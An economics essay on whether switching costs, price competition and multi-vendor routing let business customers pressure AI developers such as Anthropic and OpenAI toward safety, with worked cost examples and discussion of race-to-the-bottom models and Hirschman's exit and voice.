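# Switching Costs, Price Sensitivity and Multi-Vendor Routing as Limits on Customer Pressure for AI Safety

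## How AI models are sold and what customer pressure needs

Companies that build products on large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, mostly access them online and pay for what they use at published rates, as they do for cloud storage. This spending may give them influence over the models' developers. A buyer can pay more for a model it believes to be safer, or threaten to switch if a developer lets safety slip. The pressure considered here comes from ordinary purchasing decisions, such as choosing a model for a new product or renewing a contract, rather than from boycotts. Its strength depends on how much it costs a buyer to change supplier and how much of the benefit of safety reaches the company that pays for it.

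### From developer to buyer

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain for AI models. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China, train the models. Inference providers run models on their own computers and sell access to them. ("Inference" is the computing that turns a request into an answer.) These providers include the large cloud companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and specialists such as Together AI and Cerebras. Some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, also sell access to their models directly. The buyer's software sends its requests through an API, an interface that returns the model's answer in a form the software can use.

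Many buyers never deal with the developer. A cloud marketplace lets a company buy several developers' models under its existing contract with its cloud supplier. An aggregator such as OpenRouter offers hundreds of models from many companies through one standard API. Without an aggregator, a company has to connect to each supplier's API separately and track each one's prices and outages. OpenRouter also acts as a router, software that chooses which model or provider answers each request, for instance by cost or speed. It earns its money from a fee of 5.5% on the credits customers buy, or 5% of the equivalent price when customers use their own account with a developer. Demirer and colleagues conclude that aggregators lower switching costs and so increase competition among providers.

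Providers compete more to sell a model when its developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, and more than 20 providers sell access to some of them. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 in late 2025, mostly companies serving open-weight models. These providers undercut one another, and a few offer popular models free. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell it, and its price tends to stay higher and steadier.

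A buyer's ability to put pressure on a developer depends on which company in the supply chain receives its money. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model in late 2026, is sold directly by Anthropic and through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Under Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* schedule, customers who use the Claude Platform on AWS receive invoices in "Claude Consumption Units", at 100 units to the dollar. A company that switches between these channels changes its paperwork and perhaps its data centre, but it remains Anthropic's customer. The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing when another company hosts it, in which case a buyer who drops the model takes no revenue away from the developer.

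### How tokens are priced

Sellers charge by the token, which OpenAI defines as a small unit of information that its models process and generate. In text, a token is typically a short word or part of a longer one. Prices are set per million tokens, and one request usually involves several rates. Prompt (input) tokens are what the buyer sends. Completion (output) tokens are what the model writes back, and they cost more because the model generates them one at a time. Some models also produce reasoning tokens as they work through a request before answering. Cached tokens are parts of a prompt repeated across requests, such as standing instructions, and sellers discount them heavily because the computer can reuse earlier work.

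Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, its own top model. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens therefore costs 12 cents from either company, with 8 cents for input and 4 cents for output. If 9,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, at OpenAI's rate of $0.40 per million, the total falls to about 5 cents, excluding the initial charge for storing them.

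Few large buyers pay one flat rate. OpenAI takes 30% off for background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off for those that can wait eight. It charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service and adds 10% when a customer needs its data processed in a particular region. Buying through a cloud company does not necessarily save money. The price-comparison site CloudPrice lists the earlier GPT-6 Astra on Amazon's Bedrock service at $10 and $50, the same prices OpenAI charges.

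Models with the same token price can also produce different bills, because they differ in how much text they generate before reaching an answer and in how they split text into tokens. According to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, Anthropic has told customers that Claude models from version 4.7 onwards split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models did. A buyer comparing suppliers therefore has to look at the monthly bill for its own work.

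Over a longer period, prices have fallen by much more than any of these adjustments. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens when it opened its GPT-3 API in June 2020. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that by early 2026, economy models such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and were as good or better, a 600-fold drop. Top models have not become similarly cheap. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, so even a buyer who stays with one developer faces a large price gap between models.

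### Exit, voice and the cost of leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the standard account of what dissatisfied customers can do. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain, which he called voice and described as trying "to change, rather than escape from, an objectionable state of affairs". Exit hurts a supplier directly through lost sales but tells it little about why the customer left. A developer that sees a customer's token use fall may not know whether the cause was price, slow service, a rival's new release or a worry about safety. If the customer was buying through an aggregator, the developer may not even know who left. Customers who use voice give their reason, which they might do through a question in a procurement review, a request for a contract clause or a complaint to an account manager.

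Complaints, which Hirschman calls "voice", work better when the supplier believes the customer could leave. Hirschman also saw that voice can weaken when leaving is too easy, because the customers who care most about quality may go first and stop complaining. Loyalty keeps some of them long enough to be heard. Leaving, or "exit", achieves little if every rival has the same fault, because each firm gains customers from its rivals as it loses its own, and none loses enough business to notice. Customers who leave an AI developer over safety therefore need a safer alternative.

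Customers also face costs when they leave a vendor. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, define a product with classic switching costs as one that a buyer purchases repeatedly and finds costly to buy from a different seller. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, attributes these costs to investments that are useful only with the current seller and that the buyer would have to repeat with a new one. His examples are closing one bank account and opening another, learning a new software package, and giving up free flights promised by an airline's loyalty scheme. A company that switches AI vendors can face all three kinds of cost. It may have to negotiate a new contract and repeat its security review, rewrite and retest instructions tuned to the old model, and forfeit a discount that depended on a spending commitment.

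Two models that looked interchangeable before the first purchase may thus be quite different to a buyer a year later. Economists call it lock-in when switching costs keep a buyer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Sellers anticipate this. In the model presented in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987), firms compete hard for market share early on because customers will be profitable once they are locked in.

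Multihoming means using several models or suppliers in the same period. A company that does this has already done some of the work of moving, and it can shift part of its workload at a time. Price elasticity is the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one percent change in price. (Economists usually drop the minus sign.) At an elasticity of 1.1, a price cut of 10% raises the quantity sold by about 11%, which leaves revenue almost unchanged. The higher the elasticity a developer faces, the more business it loses when safety work raises its model's price. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run elasticity for a given model at a given provider is just above one.

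### Two kinds of safety

Buyers will pay more readily for buyer-protecting safety, which reduces their own losses, than for third-party safety, which mainly benefits other people. Buyer-protecting safety includes resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads, and a lower risk of leaking customer records. Third-party safety includes safeguards that stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon.

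Ordinary commercial incentives can go some way towards supplying buyer-protecting safety, and Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how. One developer sells access to several competing firms. Tsoy's illustration is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / n^β

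where n is the effective amount of data that has gone into safety training, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost that accidents cause when training is thin, and β governs how fast that extra cost falls as n grows. The developer first decides how much to invest in safety. It then bargains with each agency over the access fee, after which the agencies decide on their own additional safety training and compete for customers. A safer model lowers the agencies' costs, which makes access worth more to them, and the developer collects part of that gain in its fee. It therefore has a reason to invest even though, in the basic version of the model, accidents cost it nothing directly.

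The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because lower costs help each of them take sales from the others. The developer may invest too little, because it pays for all of its safety work but shares the gain with its customers. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the fee is a flat subscription on top of running costs, the developer receives 50 cents of each dollar its work is worth to an agency. It receives less with a fee per token, because a higher price per token also discourages use. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but each one bargains separately.

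Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk, and its main version has only one developer, so no agency can leave for a rival. The mechanism also works only if accidents hurt the buyer, through lost reputation or a regulator's penalty. Where the law makes a company pay for harm that its chatbot does to strangers, the company has a financial reason to prevent that harm. Changes in liability law can therefore move the line between the two kinds of safety.

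Companies have much less incentive to make AI safe when harm leads to neither legal penalties nor a damaged reputation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a market failure, in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and when they fall on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Its example is a system that people use to create intimate images of someone without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect.

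Suppose that a safeguard against misuse prevents $5 million of expected harm a month worldwide, and that one company would have borne a ten-thousandth of that harm, or $500 a month. The company gets this protection whether it buys from the careful developer or from a cheaper rival, as long as the safeguard stays in place. Its own contract matters only if it changes what the developer does. If there is a one in a hundred chance of that, choosing the careful developer has an expected return of $5 a month for the company and $50,000 for the world as a whole. Economists call such a safeguard a public good, because people who do not pay for it benefit anyway. Safety research has a similar problem, because other developers can use the findings. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that these spillovers, together with high upfront costs, probably leave exploratory safety research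 in short supply.

Third-party safety can even make a product worse for the buyer. When the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older and less capable Claude model often answers instead. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, which is a problem for companies whose rules forbid outside storage. Security teams and life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards, and eligible customers can for now avoid the retention requirement. But applying takes effort, and a biology company that has to apply gets no more protection from bioweapons than a bank that doesn't.

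A buyer that cares about strangers, or wants a reputation for caring, may still value third-party safety far more than its own share of the harm would justify.

### When a buyer stays and when it leaves

Prices, switching costs and the value of safety can all go into one comparison. Take a buyer that now uses supplier A, which is safer and dearer than supplier B but equally useful in other respects. Let pA and pB be the monthly bills for the same work, T the number of months over which the buyer compares them, S the one-time switching cost, and w the monthly value that the buyer puts on A being safer. If the buyer moves, it saves T(pA − pB) but pays S and gives up Tw. It therefore stays with A if

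T(pA − pB) ≤ S + Tw.

Dividing by T gives the smallest w that keeps the buyer where it is: the monthly price difference minus S/T.

Suppose A costs $100,000 a month, enough for about 830,000 requests of the size priced earlier at 12 cents each. B costs $80,000 a month, so a buyer looking 12 months ahead would save $240,000 by moving, before any switching cost. With no switching cost, the buyer stays only if A's greater safety is worth at least $20,000 a month to it. A switching cost of $120,000 comes to $10,000 a month over the year and lowers that threshold to $10,000. A switching cost of $300,000 exceeds the whole saving, so the buyer stays even if A's greater safety is worth nothing to it.

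The value of w includes both kinds of safety. If A's better protection against hijacking and leaks saves this company an expected $15,000 a month, and the company counts the full $500 from the misuse safeguard, w is $15,500. The company would leave for B if switching were free, but a switching cost of $120,000 keeps it with A, the safer developer, even though it does not value safety enough to pay for it.

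Now suppose the company already uses B, the cheaper and less safe supplier. To get A's safety, it has to pay both the higher bill and the switching cost, so w must be at least the price difference plus S/T. With S at $120,000, that minimum is $30,000 a month. The same company, which values A's safety at $15,500 a month, now stays with B.

| Switching cost | A buyer already with A stays if w is at least | A buyer already with B moves to A if w is at least |
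|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20,000 a month | $20,000 a month |
| $120,000 | $10,000 a month | $30,000 a month |
| $300,000 | $0 | $45,000 a month |

Switching costs therefore protect the current supplier, whether or not it is safe. In the middle row, any buyer that values A's safety at between $10,000 and $30,000 a month keeps the supplier it already has. If the buyer spreads the one-time cost over 24 months, that range narrows to between $15,000 and $25,000. A company that already uses both suppliers will have a lower S, and a supplier can lower S for other companies by offering them a credit. If A gave new customers a credit of $120,000, B's customers would again need to value A's safety at only $20,000 a month to switch.

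The same calculation shows when a threat to leave is believable. Suppose A abandons the safety work its customer cares about, so w falls to zero. A customer with a switching cost of $120,000 would save $240,000 on its bills by moving, or $120,000 after paying for the move. It then has good reason to leave, and A has to take that into account if the customer complains first. A customer with a switching cost of $300,000 would lose $60,000 by leaving, so A can ignore its complaints and keep the account for the year.

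## The view that price competition defeats pressure for safety

Customers who can easily switch developers can leave a careless one, but they can also leave a careful one that charges more. Arguments from some economists and governance researchers together suggest that most customers will leave the careful one. Models of similar ability become interchangeable, which economists call commoditization, and buyers pick the cheapest one that does the job. A developer that spends more on safety has to charge more or release later, so it loses business. Its rivals see this and avoid the same expense. Safety can therefore decline even if every buyer and developer would like more of it.

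### From interchangeable models to smaller safety budgets

The economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo make the first part of this case in *Three theses on AI value capture*, although their subject is profit, not safety. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there. A company that sends requests to a language model has no such tie, and they write that switching providers "is a configuration change". Open-weight models also limit what the leading developers can charge. When they wrote in May 2026, the most used Chinese model, MiniMax M2.5, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Many customers might value the better model at far more than $25, but competition between similar models keeps the price down.

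Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) compares AI models to electricity, which people buy without knowing which power plant produced it. Buyers who ignore who made a model cannot reward the maker for being careful. Even buyers who do consider the maker can compare prices more easily than safety, because prices are public and safety is hard to observe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, argue that customers cannot directly judge the safety of a complex model, just as they cannot judge the safety of aviation software, so they cannot adjust what they pay to the risk. Customers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but some accidents may be irreversible.

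Askell and colleagues list testing, research, slower development and lucrative products that a company decides not to build among the costs of safety work. They also note that price wars often push prices close to the cost of producing one more unit, which for a language model is mainly the computing needed to answer one more request. At that price, a developer that runs an extra misuse filter on every request loses money if its rivals run none. The price also doesn't cover research done before release, whether into safety or better models. A developer that cuts research into better models soon has an outdated product, so safety research is easier to cut.

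Delaying a release for safety work can cost a developer more than the work itself. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argues that developers recoup much of a leading model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Ball was criticising government limits on access to new models, but an extra month of a developer's own safety testing would also leave less time to sell the model before competitors catch up.

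Suppose two developers each earn $10 million a month while both maintain an expensive safeguard. If one drops the safeguard and cuts its price, that developer earns $14 million and the other earns $4 million. If both do so, each earns $8 million, because neither has a price advantage, customers keep most of the savings, and both lose some business because of accidents.

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops the safeguard |
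|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps it | $10 million | $4 million |
| Developer drops it | $14 million | $8 million |

A developer earns $4 million more by dropping the safeguard, whatever its rival does, but both are worse off if both drop it than if both keep it. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. An ordinary price war has the same structure, but the public mostly gains from its lower prices, whereas it bears part of the harm from a race to the bottom on safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 review of AI risks, describes companies that all invest less in safety than they would like and end up in much the same positions relative to one another as before.

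Some experimental evidence suggests that rivals react to each other in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants competed against an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier actions. The experiment is about competing developers, so it cannot show whether customers would reward the safer one.

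### The free-rider problem among buyers

Buyers could in principle fund a safeguard through higher prices. Suppose 1,000 companies use one developer's model, and a safeguard against large cyberattacks costs $1 million a month, however many customers there are. This adds $1,000 to each company's monthly bill. The safeguard spares each company $2,000 a month in expected harm, because an attack would hit networks they all use. Together, the companies pay $1 million a month and avoid $2 million in expected harm.

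Because the safeguard is a public good, a company that moves to a cheaper rival saves $1,000 and stays protected as long as the other 999 keep paying. Each of the others has the same incentive. As they leave, fewer customers share the cost, and once fewer than 500 remain, each pays more than the $2,000 the safeguard is worth to it. Attackers may also move to the cheaper rival's model, and the safeguard would then prevent less harm.

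The companies could solve this with a contract under which each pays only if enough others do. But that would not help if outsiders bore most of the harm. If each company bore only $500 a month of it, the 1,000 companies together would gain $500,000 from a safeguard that costs $1 million. They would turn it down even if they acted as one buyer, although it might save the rest of the world many millions.

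Free-riding is less of a problem for buyer-protecting safety, because a company that leaves a careful supplier loses the protection.

### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal model of the race to the bottom, does not include customers. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the teams' enmity, so at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

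If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

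s = μ/(en),

as long as μ is less than en. Otherwise the teams take full precautions.

When μ and enmity (e) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level (s) of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions. With enmity at 1, letting two teams see each other's capabilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because the leader takes more risks when it knows its rival is close behind.

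When μ is low, the teams differ little in skill, so a small cut in safety can decide who wins. This is the model's nearest equivalent to interchangeable products. But the model has no prices, and the winner takes the whole prize, whereas the second-best developer in a commercial market can still make sales. Askell and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that coming first pays better than coming second. They acknowledge that even this may be false, since late entrants to a market can copy the leader's research and often do better.

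*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast companies develop AI when they compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of catastrophe. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by much less than if the rule binds everyone. These numbers are illustrative, and the 75%, for instance, is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also leaves revenue from customers out of the companies' final payoff, so the model cannot show whether buyers could make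 caution profitable.

Tsoy's model of safety investment includes prices, and its extension to several developers only partly supports the price-competition view. If customers can switch freely, developers undercut one another until they earn nothing from serving customers and leave the market. If switching is somewhat difficult, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, because a rival's offer reduces the total a developer can charge but not the amount that extra safety training adds to the fee. Companies that use an open-weight model generally end up with less safety training, because no developer invests on behalf of them all. These results do not extend to third-party safety.

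### What developers have done

Anthropic has publicly cited competition as a reason for loosening a safety commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outpaced safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the new policy's statement that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

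Nine months later, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer can therefore accept some disadvantage alone, at least for a while. Both decisions concern the pace of development, and neither shows that customers had been leaving for cheaper models.

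### Where the argument can fail

The price version and the race version of the argument are in tension. The price version treats models as interchangeable, but then a lead is worth little and a developer loses little by testing for another month. The race version needs a lead to be worth enough to justify taking risks, which means buyers must see real differences between models. Ball's account could reconcile the two, because a new model can earn a great deal for a few months and then become a commodity. But Gan finds that interchangeability can also slow the race. If every company published its research findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real open releases don't meet that condition, since they come with a delay and companies keep some research private.

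The view also requires models to be close substitutes for one another in the buyer's work. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that AI companies may learn enough from heavy use of their models to keep an advantage in some areas, possibly including coding. One commenter on their essay cited a US government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro as evidence that Chinese open models are falling further behind. Axios describes Anthropic as betting that developers will pay extra for "safety and precision". Switching costs also keep some buyers with a more expensive supplier.

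Some safety work improves the product. Training a model on human feedback, one of the methods that Tsoy counts as safety investment, also makes it better at following instructions. A developer that cuts such work may lose customers. Askell and colleagues allow for this, since their argument requires only that safety work speeds up development less than other uses of the same money. The argument is therefore strongest for safeguards that buyers find inconvenient or never notice, such as refusing dangerous biology questions.

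A legal minimum would change the developers' incentives. In the two-developer example, dropping the safeguard earns a developer an extra $4 million a month whatever its rival does. If liability or fines cost more than that, keeping the safeguard is always the better choice. Buyers would also no longer be tempted to free-ride, because no supplier could offer a lower price by leaving the safeguard out. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability, industry rules and market pressure together make unsafe drugs expensive for their makers.

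In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from buyers to the developer leaves safety investment unchanged, because the developer raises its fees to cover the cost. Adding new liability raises investment if better training can prevent the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly reduces profits, which leaves companies less able to pay for safety.

National rules also leave room for competition from abroad. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so countries might compete to offer looser rules. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), US developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead. A country could apply its rules to every model sold there, including foreign ones, but would find it harder to enforce them against a company that downloads a foreign open-weight model and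 runs it on its own computers.

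## The view that easy switching gives customers power over safety

People who expect customers to make AI safer often combine two arguments. The first is that safety helps sell models, because businesses don't want models that leak their data, obey attackers or embarrass them. The second is that customers who can easily switch vendors have bargaining power and can use it to demand safer products. Either could be true without the other. Safety could win a sale even if the customer could never switch afterwards, and customers with bargaining power might use it to get a lower price instead.

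### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic is the developer most closely associated with the claim that safety attracts customers. Its statement of purpose and values, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, sets the goal of a "race to the top" in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". The company calls building such systems a collective responsibility and adds that "the market agrees". In the commercial version of this race, customers choose the safer model, rivals copy its safeguards to win them back, and the leader has to develop better ones.

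In Kahn's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (2025), a Fortune profile, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to businesses, which "value trust and reliability". He also argued that selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to the public, because consumer companies tend to earn money from advertising and so have a reason to make their products addictive.

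Some customers seem to have asked for safety. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. By late 2025 Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, and the number on course to spend over $100,000 a year had risen sevenfold in twelve months.

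It is hard to tell how much of that growth came from safety. Kahn attributes the growth largely to Claude's performance, especially in coding. The design company Figma chose Claude for a product that builds working apps because Claude wrote better code, and Microsoft switched some office features from OpenAI's models to Claude because Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Anthropic's executives treat safety and reliability as almost the same thing, so a customer who likes Claude because it follows instructions may be evidence that safety sells or just that a good product sells.

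The race to the top doesn't depend only on customers. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei has described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how capable its models become, as an example for other companies to follow. Rivals might adopt similar policies to satisfy regulators or attract researchers, so the spread of these policies is not evidence that buyers demanded them. The spread has also been slow in places, with Meta publishing its own version about 17 months after Anthropic. If rivals copy a safeguard quickly, it no longer helps the company that paid to develop it win sales. Anthropic makes copying easier by publishing its safety research, which benefits the public but shortens any commercial advantage.

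### How far the selling point reaches

Customer spending on safety that protects buyers helps protect third parties mainly when the same work does both. The several kinds of work that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, described to Kahn differ a good deal in this respect. Anthropic runs separate AI models that screen users' requests for attempts to get around Claude's safeguards and check Claude's answers. A bank wants this screening to keep strangers from tricking its chatbot into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. The same screening also makes it harder to get instructions for a bioweapon.

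Other safety work benefits the bank much less. Anthropic leaves some scientific papers on dangerous viruses out of Claude's training data, and it has a team that investigates suspicious users. That team found Chinese hackers using Claude to break into critical infrastructure networks in Vietnam. Most of Anthropic's customers would have noticed no difference in the product if the hackers had gone undetected.

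Developers can sell the two kinds of safety as a package. Anthropic's information sheet for business customers lists its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside Constitutional AI, a method of training Claude on written principles that the company says aligns it with "human and business values". A customer who buys Claude for its good behaviour then helps to fund the rest. But a developer can remove the part its customers don't notice and still make the sale. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause development, and its revenue still grew by 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Many other things affected those sales, but there is no sign that Anthropic lost many customers over the pledge.

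Safety measures that protect third parties can also put customers off. Mowshowitz considers that 45% disappointing by Anthropic's standards and mentions several troubles at the company, including unpopular releases, a strong new model from OpenAI, and Fable's data retention rules, which support misuse monitoring. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) quotes, Amodei said that the company is under great commercial pressure and that "all this safety stuff we do" makes it even harder.

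This selling point applies least to the largest risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning to prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A customer can't escape such a catastrophe by choosing a safer supplier. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety in the same prospectus. That would be a strange choice if the company expected investors to see those costs as an investment in future sales.

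### Bargaining with a second supplier

A customer can use the threat of leaving to ask for protections that a developer doesn't normally offer. The customer would need to start preparing some months before its contract came up for renewal. It would open an account with a second developer, complete a security review, and run a sample of its real work through both models, adjusting its instructions until both gave acceptable results. It would also avoid promising the first developer a minimum volume for the following year, since that would limit how much work it could move.

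The customer could then make written demands, such as the results of independent tests of how easily attackers can hijack each new model, and notice within 72 hours of any incident that exposes the customer's data. If the developer refused, the customer would move part of its work to the second supplier. Moving only part limits the damage if the new supplier disappoints, and the customer can still move more later.

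Suppose a company spends $1.2 million a year with supplier A and already uses supplier B for a few small tasks. About 20% of its work with A involves customer records. B charges the same price and accepts the company's safety demands, which the company expects to save it $60,000 a year in losses from leaks and hijacking. Moving the customer-records work to B would cost $30,000, mostly for retesting. If A refuses the demands, the company comes out $30,000 ahead in the first year by moving that work, so A should believe the company's threat to move it. A would lose $240,000 a year in sales, or perhaps $120,000 after saving on computing. If meeting the demands would cost A $40,000 a year, A does better to agree.

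The result changes if the company has no second supplier ready. It would have to negotiate a contract and complete a full security review before moving, which might raise the cost to $200,000. The result also changes if the company asks for a safeguard against misuse of the model by criminals. In the earlier example, a company's own share of the harm prevented by such a safeguard was $500 a month, or $6,000 a year. Even if moving to B prevented all of that harm, the saving would not cover the cost of the move.

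| What the company asks for | Value to the company in the first year | Cost of moving | Result of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection from leaks and hijacking, with a second supplier ready | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 gain |
| The same protection, with no second supplier | $60,000 | $200,000 | $140,000 loss |
| A safeguard against misuse, with a second supplier ready | $6,000 | $30,000 | $24,000 loss |

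A company that cares about strangers for their own sake would value the misuse safeguard more, and its threat to switch might then be believable.

Even a believable threat may win only small concessions. The company in this example would be a large customer but not an unusual one, since PitchBook (2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. If Anthropic were supplier A, the company would be moving $60,000 of business a quarter, or about one dollar in every 280,000 of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. That might be enough to win an incident notice, which a developer can easily give to one customer. Delaying a release or changing how a model is trained affects every customer, and no developer would do either to keep $60,000 a quarter.

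### Using the threat to get a lower price

Supplier A could also offer the company a discount instead of the protections. The company would gain $30,000 by moving, so a discount slightly above that, about 2.5% of its annual bill, would persuade it to stay. A would prefer this to providing the protections for free, which would cost it $40,000. Both sides would do better if A provided the protections and charged $20,000 extra for them. The company would then be $40,000 better off, and A would lose only $20,000. But the company would be paying half the cost of the extra safety. Its purchasing department might still choose the discount, because the discount is certain, while the protections' $60,000 value is an estimate based on losses that may never happen.

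Recent complaints from businesses have been mostly about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an early Anthropic investor who says companies are "waking up" to how much they spend on Claude. It also cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

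IBM is one buyer with several working suppliers. It uses Claude together with other models in Project Bob, a tool for writing and modernising software. Rob Thomas, its chief commercial officer, gave price as the reason for using more than one supplier. He told Kahn that the product needed Claude to satisfy users, but that "if we'd only built on Claude we'd probably miss the mark on price". IBM may also have negotiated over safety, but companies rarely publish their contracts, so this is hard to check.

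Developers have good reason to make such threats less believable. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic needs to integrate itself so deeply into its customers' work that "it would be almost impossible to switch". A developer that managed this could refuse customers' demands about both safety and price.

### When the most demanding customers leave first

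Easy switching can also weaken pressure by removing the people who complain. In the 1970 book, Hirschman's example is a public school whose quality falls. The parents who care most about education and can afford private school move their children there. The public school loses the parents best able to explain what has gone wrong, and it has little financial reason to win them back. Hirschman thought a tight monopoly might be better in cases like this, because the demanding parents would have to stay and argue.

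A developer could lose its most demanding customers in the same way. Suppose it has 100 customers who each spend the same amount, and ten of them read its test results and ask about incidents. If it cuts its testing and those ten leave for a more careful rival, it loses 10% of its revenue and nearly everyone who would have asked it to restore the tests. The other 90 chose it for price or speed, so its managers may well try to make up the lost revenue with lower prices and faster releases.

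The ten customers who left are now better protected against leaks. But criminals can still use the careless developer's model to attack their networks, and these customers no longer have any influence over that developer. Third-party safety therefore depends partly on which customers stay and complain.

Multihoming can reduce this problem. A company that moves 20% of its work is still a customer for the other 80%, so the developer has a reason to listen when the company explains the move. This only works if someone explains the move, which may not happen when software shifts requests between models automatically. Hirschman also came to accept that exit does not always weaken voice. In East Germany in 1989, growing emigration drove many of those who stayed to protest.

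In a 1974 article revisiting the book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman gives reasons to expect customers to complain about safety even where leaving is easy. Customers switch products when they dislike a food's taste or a car's looks, but they complain when the food is a health hazard or the car is unsafe. Hirschman argues that some people find campaigning for the public good rewarding, so they take part even though the free-rider argument predicts they would leave the effort to others. Complaints are also especially useful when sellers don't yet know how to meet a demand. This applies to AI safety, since developers are still working out how to make their models safe.

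Hirschman's main example of this change from exit to voice was the behaviour of large American universities as shareholders. In the early 1970s, they generally kept their shares in companies whose conduct they objected to, such as pollution or racial discrimination, and tried to change it from within. Students and faculty had pushed them to act, whereas a company's purchasing department answers to a finance director, who may see little point in arguing at length about bioweapons safeguards unless the company's own employees or customers start asking about them.

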